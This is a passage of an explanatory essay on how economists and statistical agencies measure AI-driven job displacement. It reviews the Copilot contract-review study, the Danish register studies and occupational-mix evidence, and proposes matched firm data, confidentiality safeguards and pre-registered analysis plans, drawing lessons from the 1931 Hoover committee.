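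Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger identified firms that had adopted AI by their job advertisements for staff to integrate generative AI into the business. *Execution and Evaluation* reports that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9 per cent relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. Slower hiring accounted for the fall, and senior employment showed no break in its trend.

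But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do already differ from those that don't, so comparing the two can badly mislead. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 large companies that already stored their software on GitHub, a platform owned by Microsoft. Some of them bought GitHub Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Relative to companies that never bought it, these adopters' technical hiring fell by 10.1 per cent after November 2022, while their technical workforce grew by 6.7 per cent. A researcher could use the same companies to argue that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them, depending on the measure chosen.

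Both figures came largely from the hiring boom. The firms that later adopted AI had recruited heavily in 2021, so their hiring had further to fall, and the people they had recruited were still on the payroll.

Lindsey Raymond and Eleanor Dillon therefore used the dates on which large companies review their GitHub contracts. Companies schedule these reviews well in advance, and buying Copilot was easiest then because the lawyers, security staff and buyers were already meeting. The companies had set the dates before Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023. A company with a review in February was thus likely to adopt sooner than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its need for programmers.

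A year after the review, companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than those still waiting for theirs. Their technical hiring had dropped from about 55 people a quarter to about 51. Only about one company in five had adopted because of the review, so if the review affected hiring only through Copilot, those companies must account for the whole drop:

effect of adopting = effect of the review on hiring ÷ effect of the review on adoption.

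Dividing by 0.2 makes the effect about five times as large. Raymond and Dillon used logarithms and estimated that technical hiring fell 29 per cent, from 55 hires a quarter to about 39. Layoffs and resignations did not rise, and the total number of technical staff did not detectably change within the year.

The fall was mainly in junior jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Hiring of junior software engineers dropped by roughly 40 per cent, while companies hired as many experienced ones as before. This is better evidence than payroll totals that companies turned away from juniors, because it compares junior hiring directly with experienced hiring. Companies also became choosier about the experienced engineers they hired, who had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than earlier recruits and were more likely to have a postgraduate degree.

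Contract reviews might coincide with annual budgets, when companies also decide how many people to hire. To test for this, Raymond and Dillon checked reviews that took place before Copilot existed and found no effect on technical hiring. The later reviews also had no effect on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals. Larger companies tended to have earlier reviews, but the results didn't change after allowing for different trends by company size. Dillon works for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though a finding that Copilot reduces junior hiring is unlikely to help Microsoft sell it.

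Their study also comes closer than any other to the division that 1930s investigators wanted. Technical hiring began to fall ten months before Copilot's launch. At companies that never adopted it, average monthly hiring across all jobs fell from 2.7 to 1.8 per cent of the workforce between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that the wider contraction accounts for at least half of the drop in technical hiring after 2022. If they had compared programmers with, say, nurses, they would have attributed much of that share to AI.

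The result covers one kind of work at companies with about 8,000 employees on average. The data end in June 2025, before businesses widely used coding agents that carry out whole projects. The result also leaves out people who found work at smaller companies instead, and jobs at competitors that lost business to the adopters.

### Two answers from Denmark

Denmark has records that link every wage payment to a worker and an employer, which Lubin and Clague lacked. Two teams have used these records and reached different conclusions.

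Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined the records with surveys from late 2023 and 2024. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that the surveys covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. They compared people and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with those that had not. In the March 2026 version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, with estimates precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. The same held for early-career jobs. But employers had rearranged tasks and created new ones, such as checking what the AI produced.

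In September, economists at the Danish central bank reported that employment had fallen well below trend at firms that adopted AI (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, 2026). They used an official survey to identify firms that first used AI in 2023, then compared each firm's employment with a projection from its own path in 2021 and 2022. Relative to these projections, employment at adopters had fallen about 6 per cent further than at comparable non-adopters after two years, and 11 per cent further by late 2025. Again the reason was less hiring, not more layoffs. Employment at adopters was about 25 per cent below trend in exposed occupations, compared with 7 per cent in other occupations.

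The whole decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff. Larger adopters stayed on trend, although they moved jobs from exposed to less exposed occupations. This is consistent with Raymond and Dillon's finding that hiring at large companies fell too little to reduce the technical workforce within a year.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Humlum and Vestergaard's stop at about the end of 2024, and the central bank's gap nearly doubled after its two-year mark. The projection may also explain part of the difference. A firm that grew by 10 per cent a year in 2021 and 2022 was recovering from the pandemic, and few firms keep that up for three more years. If adopters had grown faster than non-adopters in those years, they would fall further behind their projected paths even without AI. Bonin and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the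 effect of AI, because a firm's decision to adopt it may be part of a wider plan that also covers hiring.

They also show how much the answer depends on the records used. When they repeated the exercise with the same firms' annual accounts, the result was compatible with anything from an 8 per cent fall to a 5 per cent rise. They found that adoption explained only about a quarter of the extra job losses in exposed industries. The rest occurred because those industries had more firms that were shrinking anyway.

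### The mix of occupations

A broader measure asks whether Americans as a whole are changing jobs faster than they used to. If s is an occupation's share of all employment, the change in the mix between two dates is

D = ½ × sum of |s₁ − s₀| over all occupations.

Suppose clerks fall from 10 to 8 per cent of workers, carers rise from 5 to 7 per cent, and nothing else changes. D is then 2 per cent, the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to turn the old mix into the new one.

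The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked changes in the mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first 33 months as broadly stable. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the acceleration had begun before AI was widespread. It also found no relation between AI exposure scores and changes in employment or unemployment. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports similar results for June 2026, with no jump in occupational change and no increase in how long workers from the most exposed jobs stayed unemployed.

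These findings are strong evidence against sudden mass displacement, but the measure is too broad to show much about young workers. If young people in exposed occupations were 3 per cent of all workers, and a tenth of them moved into other occupations, D would rise by only 0.3 per cent. If a firm hired an experienced programmer instead of a beginner, D would not change.

History suggests that even a very important technology can take decades to show up in the mix of occupations. In 2025 the economists David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers found that the American mix changed more slowly from 1990 to 2017 than at any other time since 1880, although computers and the internet spread through nearly every office in those years. Steam power and electricity transformed the labour market far more, but over several decades, so a check of the occupational mix four years after the first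 power stations opened would have shown little effect from electricity.

AI is spreading faster than electricity did, so the delay may be shorter. The mix was stable up to 2026, as one would expect either if AI were going to have little effect or if a large change were just beginning. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* is more sceptical, calling the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems too strong for junior programmers now that Raymond and Dillon's results are available, but fair for most other occupations.

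### What a recession would do to the comparison

The term λ removes a recession from the estimate only if it hits exposed and less exposed occupations equally hard. Suppose AI lowers employment in exposed occupations by 4 per cent. A financial crisis then lowers it by another 6 per cent there, because banks and software companies suffer most, and by 2 per cent elsewhere. The measured gap is

(4 + 6) − 2 = 8 percentage points,

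twice the effect of AI. If the recession instead began in construction and manufacturing, and cost those trades 6 per cent and offices 2 per cent, the gap would be (4 + 2) − 6 = 0, and AI would seem to have done nothing.

Comparing young workers with older ones would not solve this, since firms short of money usually stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. Controlling for each firm would help when a company cuts all types of staff equally, but a bank in trouble may cancel its graduate intake and keep its cashiers.

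It might take both the new technique and the slump to cause the layoffs, as at the stove factory.

A recession would distort Raymond and Dillon's comparison less, because companies with early and late reviews would go through the same slump. But their method needs companies that have not yet adopted AI, and by mid-2025, 62 per cent of the companies in their sample had bought Copilot. In Denmark the share of firms using AI rose from 15 per cent in 2023 to 43 per cent in 2025, and Bonin and colleagues already consider the remaining firms too unusual to serve as a comparison group.

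## How to design a system for tracking AI displacement

As more firms adopt AI, researchers lose the non-adopters they need for comparison, and they can't later record how a firm worked before it adopted AI. A government that wants to measure displacement in the next recession therefore has to decide now what to record. Hoover's advisory committee faced a similar decision in 1931, and much of its plan is still worth carrying out.

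### What became of the 1931 plan

In its report, published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the committee proposed monthly figures on production, employment, payrolls and hours, all from the same firms and for the same period. Otherwise a change in output per man-hour might only reflect a change in which firms had replied. The committee also wanted investigators to trace a sample of laid-off workers to learn how long they were out of work and how much pay and skill they lost. It proposed that a permanent body of the heads of the statistical agencies look for duplicated work.

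The government carried out much of this plan, but slowly. Most of the dates below come from *The First Hundred Years*, a history of the Bureau, and from its chapter on *Isador Lubin*, who became commissioner in 1933.

| Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Cover more industries, especially construction | By 1932 the Bureau had reports from 64,000 establishments and a new construction series from about 10,000 firms |
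| Collect hours | Monthly series began in 1932 |
| Correct the factory figures against the Census of Manufactures | Began in 1934 |
| Give the Bureau another $200,000 for the next year | Funds rose by $181,000, then fell by $130,000 the year after |
| Set up a permanent coordinating body | Roosevelt created the Central Statistical Board in July 1933, and Congress gave it a five-year term in 1935 |
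| Make productivity studies a continuing duty of the Bureau | Congress did so in June 1940 |
| Match output, hours and employment at identical firms | The National Research Project surveyed over 700 plants, but only as a temporary inquiry that began in December 1936 |

The Bureau had $399,000 in the year to June 1931, so the committee was asking Congress to raise its budget by half. Congress nearly did so for one year, but much of the increase was a supplement, and supplements often arrived too late in the year for the Bureau to allocate them.

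The delays mattered because each series began after the period for which economists most needed it. The hours series started deep in the slump, so nobody could use it to compare working hours in the slump with those in the 1920s boom. The order to study productivity, which is still in the U.S. Code as *Studies of productivity and labor costs in industries*, came just before war production put the unemployed back to work.

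### An industry of 100,000 workers

An invented example shows why the timing and the matching matter. Two groups of states each have 100,000 people who process insurance claims. In the first group, half the firms adopt AI and can do the same work with 20 per cent fewer people. They also cut their prices and gain work that would have employed 10,000 people before AI, half of it from rival firms and half from new customers. In the second group, regulators have not yet allowed the software.

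Apart from the new customers, demand is the same in both groups. It rises by 10 per cent in a boom, then falls to 10 per cent below its starting point in a recession.

| Period | States without AI | Adopters in AI states | Other firms in AI states | Total in AI states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Boom | 110,000 | 52,000 | 50,000 | 102,000 |
| Recession | 90,000 | 44,000 | 40,000 | 84,000 |

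In the boom, the first group has already lost 8,000 jobs to AI, although no firm has laid anyone off. In the recession, the true loss is 6,000. Investigators who relied on a single kind of evidence during the recession would get very different answers depending on which kind they used.

| Evidence | Result for the AI states |
|---|---|
| Household survey | About 29 respondents before AI and 24 in the recession, too few to show a change |
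| Employers' stated reasons | 4,000 jobs lost to AI, if adopters cite it for half of their layoffs |
| Exposure score | 40 per cent of the work exposed, with no estimate of jobs |
| Output per worker | 11,000 jobs saved by greater efficiency |
| Adopters compared with other firms in the same states | 4,000 jobs preserved by AI |
| AI states compared with the others since the boom | Almost no effect |
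| AI states compared with the others since before AI | 6,000 jobs lost |

The figure from output per worker is too high because it assumes that the new customers would have come without AI. The comparison between firms gets the direction of the effect wrong, making AI seem to have protected jobs at the firms that adopted it. Adopters have cut 12 per cent of their jobs and the other firms 20 per cent, but the other firms lost some of those jobs because adopters took their work.

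Comparing whole states avoids that error only if the figures start early enough. Since the boom, employment has fallen by 17.6 per cent in the AI states and 18.2 per cent in the others. An agency that began collecting figures during the boom would conclude that AI had made almost no difference, because the jobs that firms never created would already be missing from its first count.

Investigators need to know which firms use AI and when they started, to tell the two groups of states apart. They also need employment figures from before the software arrived for every firm in the industry, including those without AI. They can then use output figures to explain the result. In the recession, AI saved the labour of 11,000 people, and the new customers brought back work for 5,000.

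Real states would never match this neatly. If investigators could only estimate that the recession alone would have eliminated between 8 and 12 per cent of jobs in the AI states, they would have to report that AI eliminated between 4,000 and 8,000 jobs. If the adopters also won customers in the second group of states, that group would no longer show what happens without AI.

### Record AI use before the next recession

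In an instruction attached to the 2026 federal budget, Congress told the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects on the economy, "including job loss, creation, and displacement". Nine senators followed up with a letter to the Bureau, the Labor Department and the Census Bureau. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) sets out what the agencies could do in response.

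The Foundation, a think tank, would add questions to the monthly household survey about whether people had used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. People can usually answer such questions, whereas in 1930 few could say whether they had lost their job to a machine. The survey already covers employment, hours and earnings, so researchers could compare AI users with non-users directly. They would still have too few respondents to study most occupations.

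The Foundation also wants questions about AI in the next National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, for which the Bureau will start interviewing a new group of young people in 2027. The Bureau interviews each group repeatedly over decades. Unless the first round includes these questions, researchers will have no reliable way to learn how participants used AI before most of them started their careers. The survey won't cover older workers, who would need a separate study.

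All of this would provide a baseline for the next recession, but not one that predates AI. States have wage records from before ChatGPT, but not the date on which each employer adopted AI. AI companies' billing records could supply many of those dates, and would probably be more accurate than a manager's memory in 2027 of what the firm used in 2023. The billing records would miss employees who used free accounts on their own initiative.

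### Match AI use, output, hours and employment at the same firms

In the 1920s the Bureau calculated output per man-hour by combining production figures from the Census of Manufactures with employment figures from its own monthly returns. Federal data on AI use and employment are also collected separately. According to *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026), agencies do not connect firms' survey answers about AI to what happened to the firms' workers, and the surveys often ask only whether a firm uses AI. A firm with one chatbot subscription and a firm that has automated its whole claims department would both answer yes.

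The Census Bureau's linked wage records arrive four to six months late and omit occupation. A growing number of states collect job titles, hours or job locations with their wage records. The Foundation would like every state to do so, which would let researchers follow individual occupations with far larger samples than any household survey provides.

The system would still lack data on output, and without it a firm that cuts staff because its sales have fallen looks the same as one that cuts staff while its sales grow. The government could get sales figures for many firms from tax records or existing business surveys and adjust them for price changes, though it could easily miss a price cut driven by AI.

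Matched data let researchers in Denmark and France compare a firm's use of AI with its hiring and total employment. American researchers have had to rely on substitutes such as job advertisements or the records of a single payroll company.

AI companies hold some of the missing information. In August 2026 the acting Labor Secretary, Keith Sonderling, said the department had signed data-sharing agreements with firms including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, because "the government does not have the data" (Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026)). The companies are to share information about how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go, and Sonderling promised to publish the findings. Industry totals would show how fast AI is spreading, but to estimate its effect on jobs, statisticians need to know which firms use it.

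The Foundation notes that AI companies define usage inconsistently. This would be a problem even if researchers had records for individual firms. If an insurer switches from one company's model to another's, it will seem from the first company's records to have stopped using AI. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited publications, argues that AI companies' data are not enough. Researchers also need data from workers and from firms that adopt AI, as well as independent tests of what the tools can do. This seems right, particularly because AI companies have a commercial interest in how the results look.

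### Protect the firms and people in the records

Firms will hesitate to let an agency combine data on their software, staff and sales in one file. In his memorandum for the 1931 committee, Clague warned that a firm might refuse to let one agency pass its figures to another, and that the figures would be harder to keep confidential as more agencies had access to them.

He suggested a way round this that would still work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics would collect hours from a group of iron producers and send their names to the Bureau of Mines, which already knew how much each produced. The Bureau of Mines would send back only the group's total output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could then calculate output per man-hour without learning any one firm's production.

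A modern version would have AI companies send the Census Bureau each business customer's identity and monthly usage, but not the text of any conversation. The Census Bureau would match this data to wage records and publish results only for groups large enough that no single firm could be identified. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Statistical System*, a confidentiality law already protects data that federal statistical agencies collect for statistical purposes, and Congress has set up a pilot National Secure Data Service. Small industries would still be hard to protect, because if a state has only two large insurers, each could subtract its own figures from the total to find the other's.

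Firms that volunteer their data may also differ from those that refuse. The 1931 committee expected this problem with data on hours, which many firms could not supply. It advised the Bureau to calculate a separate employment index for the firms that reported hours and compare it with the index for all firms. If the two agreed for several months, the Bureau could trust the smaller group. Statisticians could run the same check on firms that share their AI records.

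### Cover growing industries and count hires not made

Federal Reserve statisticians found that the Bureau's factory employment figures drifted downward by nearly 2 per cent a year because the Bureau was slow to add new industries and new firms. At that rate, steady employment would have looked like a fall of almost 10 per cent after five years. Anyone using the figures to look for jobs lost to machines would have found many losses that had not happened.

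The same error could occur with AI. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* points out that standard statistics may not fully capture the work that new technologies create. Someone who checks an AI system's decisions on insurance claims might be recorded as a claims clerk, a software tester or a consultant. It would help to update the official list of occupations more often, and to record job titles in the employer's own words so that statisticians could reclassify old records once a new occupation had a name.

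Wage records also omit independent contractors. If an insurer replaces 100 clerks with software and 30 freelancers, its wage records will show a loss of 100 jobs, although the net loss is 70. Beech notes that tax records include contractors' income, but researchers may wait a year or more for those records.

Statisticians can't count the hires that a firm decided against, but they can estimate them from a comparison group. In the claims example, suppose a fifth of the workers leave during the boom year. Firms in the states without AI must replace 20,000 people and add 10,000, so they hire 30,000. Firms in the AI states replace 20,000 and add 2,000, so they hire 22,000. The difference of 8,000 is the number of hires not made, and it appears a year before the first layoff.

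The government's monthly survey of job openings and turnover counts hires and departures by industry, but not by occupation. The senators suggested adding the occupation and pay of everyone who joins or leaves. The Foundation advises against this because only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete the survey each month, and a longer form might lead some of them to stop responding. If the wage records included occupations, statisticians could get the same information for almost every employer by tracking the names on each firm's payroll, though some months later.

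Job advertisements arrive faster but are less reliable. Beech cites a 2024 analysis in which 18 to 22 per cent of online listings were for jobs the company never intended to fill. If that share changes, the number of advertisements can rise or fall with no change in hiring.

### Keep tracing people until few are missing

Clague and Couper lost track of about half the rubber workers in Hartford, which left the main result for that city in doubt. *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI* (Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, 2025), the report of a University of Notre Dame workshop, recommends new government data that track individual workers over long periods. Wage records make this much cheaper than it was in 1929, because researchers need to send interviewers to find only the people who disappear from the records.

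A good sample would include people who left firms that use AI and similar people who left firms that don't. Layoff notices would be a poor source of names. Employers send them to state and local governments but not to any federal agency, and the notices leave out small employers, remote workers and contractors. Wage records from both kinds of firm would also include people who resigned, some of whom may have left because they expected to lose their jobs.

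As in Hartford, the people researchers can't find create uncertainty that a larger sample can't reduce. Suppose researchers draw 2,000 names and find 1,600 of the people. Finding another 200 would halve this uncertainty. Drawing 2,000 more names and finding 80% of those people would leave it unchanged, so the money should go toward finding people already in the sample.

### Publish a range, and keep employers' reasons out of it

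Employers' explanations help locate layoffs, but they belong in a separate table because adding them to a statistical estimate would count some jobs twice and include others that AI did not affect. The Foundation's proposed annual survey would ask workers whether AI had changed the size of their team in the past six months. That question has the same weakness as the one the census asked in 1930. It would be safer to ask how many people are on the team and what software it uses, then infer the cause from the comparison.

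An agency should publish its estimate as a range and state the assumption behind each end. For the claims industry, it might report that AI had removed between 4,000 and 8,000 jobs, depending on how many jobs the AI states would have lost to the recession without AI. Readers who know the industry could then debate that assumption instead of the whole figure. A single number would hide the assumption that mattered most, as Jerome's four answers for the tyre factories showed.

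Fast indicators need even more care. In January 1930, Hoover used the first returns from an experimental weekly employment index to announce that "the tide of employment has changed in the right direction". Frances Perkins, then New York State's Industrial Commissioner, objected that the figures covered too short a period, and the Bureau's regular monthly figures for January supported her. In the summer of 2026, Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh set up a task force to look for new, more up-to-date data for policymakers. Daily usage records or job advertisements could provide this, but an agency should publish them as early signs, not as estimates of displacement.

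### Fix the comparison and the analysis in advance

Even with excellent records, results can depend on which data researchers choose. Economists at the Danish central bank got a much less clear result when they used the same firms' annual accounts. Researchers who can choose the data, starting date and comparison group after seeing the results can reach almost any conclusion, sometimes without realising it.

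An agency could prevent much of this by publishing its plan before the data arrive. The plan would specify the comparison group, the first month of the baseline, the measure of AI use and how to treat firms that close. For the claims industry, it would call for comparing whole states, because firms that adopt AI compete with other firms in the same state. Economists could still try other methods later, provided they said which results came from the original plan.

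The plan would also need to choose one exposure score. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. TechInformed reports that the Bureau says the categories do not distinguish work that AI takes over from work that it helps people do, and are not forecasts of job losses. The Bureau in fact expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7 per cent, compared with nearly 4 per cent for all occupations. The categories could still help sort workers into groups if the Bureau kept the 2026 version unchanged and published any revision alongside it.

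A published plan also gives statisticians some protection from politicians. In the spring of 1932, Labor Secretary William Doak told reporters that employment was rising. The Bureau's commissioner, Ethelbert Stewart, told Doak that the figures did not support this. Doak then refused to recommend that the President exempt Stewart, who was 74, from a new retirement rule, and Stewart lost his job that July. In the summer of 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her without evidence of rigging the data. The Senate confirmed her successor, Brett Matsumoto, a longtime Bureau economist, in August 2026.

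The same risk applies to AI. Sonderling has said he expects AI to help workers more than replace them and to create new jobs. He may be right, but his department oversees the Bureau, so the public will have more reason to trust a reassuring result if the Bureau chose its method before anyone knew the answer.

### Cost and paperwork

Much of the work in any such system falls to employers' staff. During the early 1920s the Bureau and the US Employment Service both asked for employment figures, and New Jersey and Pennsylvania became so tired of the duplication that they refused to cooperate with the Bureau. With response rates now falling, every new question risks a similar refusal.

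Adding an occupation to each wage record is less work than filling in a new survey, but a payroll clerk still has to decide whether a "customer happiness associate" is a sales worker or a customer service representative. The Foundation suggests that language models could help match job titles to official codes. A common standard would also spare a company with staff in 30 states from following 30 sets of rules. A House committee's draft budget for 2027 recommends that the Labor Department develop one.

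The federal government has little direct control over what the states collect. Congress could require the new fields by law or pay states to add them, or the department could write a voluntary standard. A voluntary standard would be the cheapest option, but the data might then be missing some of the largest states.

Coordination should be easier than it was in 1931. The permanent body that Hoover's committee wanted now exists, as the White House budget office appoints a chief statistician and runs a council of the statistical agencies. Responsibility for AI is less settled. The administration's AI Action Plan told the Labor Department to create an AI Workforce Research Hub, which had not yet opened when GovAI's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* proposed ways for it to collect data.

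Congress is considering several bills, including the U.S. Senate's *S. 4742* (2026), which Senators Kelly, Banks and Young introduced in June to improve federal measurement of AI's effects on the workforce. A House committee has advanced the AWARE Act, which would require the Bureau to compile statistics on AI adoption, according to Traders Union's *House committee advances bill to expand AI workforce data collection*. Adoption statistics would repeat the present problem unless the Bureau could match them to employment data from the same firms.

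### Would existing statistics be enough?

One can reasonably argue for spending the money elsewhere. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that researchers can answer many more questions than they could in 2017, partly because the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey now measures the use of AI periodically, although important gaps remain. Economists have already used existing records to find the fall in junior hiring. The household survey needs money just to maintain its quality, and a better measure of unemployment would be useful whatever effect AI has on jobs.

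A tracking system can also use existing statistics to identify occupations to watch. Parker's *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports the Bureau's finding that employment in 18 highly exposed occupations fell by 0.2 per cent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 per cent. But this one-percentage-point gap could have many causes, including the relocation of call centres and the end of a hiring boom. Beech concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is driving changes in the labour market.

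If AI put a tenth of the workforce out of work during a period of growth, the existing surveys would show it within months. They would be much worse at identifying job losses caused by AI in a recession, when governments would have to decide whether to stimulate spending or pay for retraining. The Roosevelt administration faced the same choice, and its economists argued about it until the war because they lacked matched records from before the slump.

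A government with little money could start by collecting the information it cannot recover later. It would ask firms when they began to use AI, what work the AI does and how much they use it, and it would add occupations to wage records. Researchers could still use pay records to trace displaced workers five years from now, but by then few managers will remember which tasks their staff did before the firm adopted AI.
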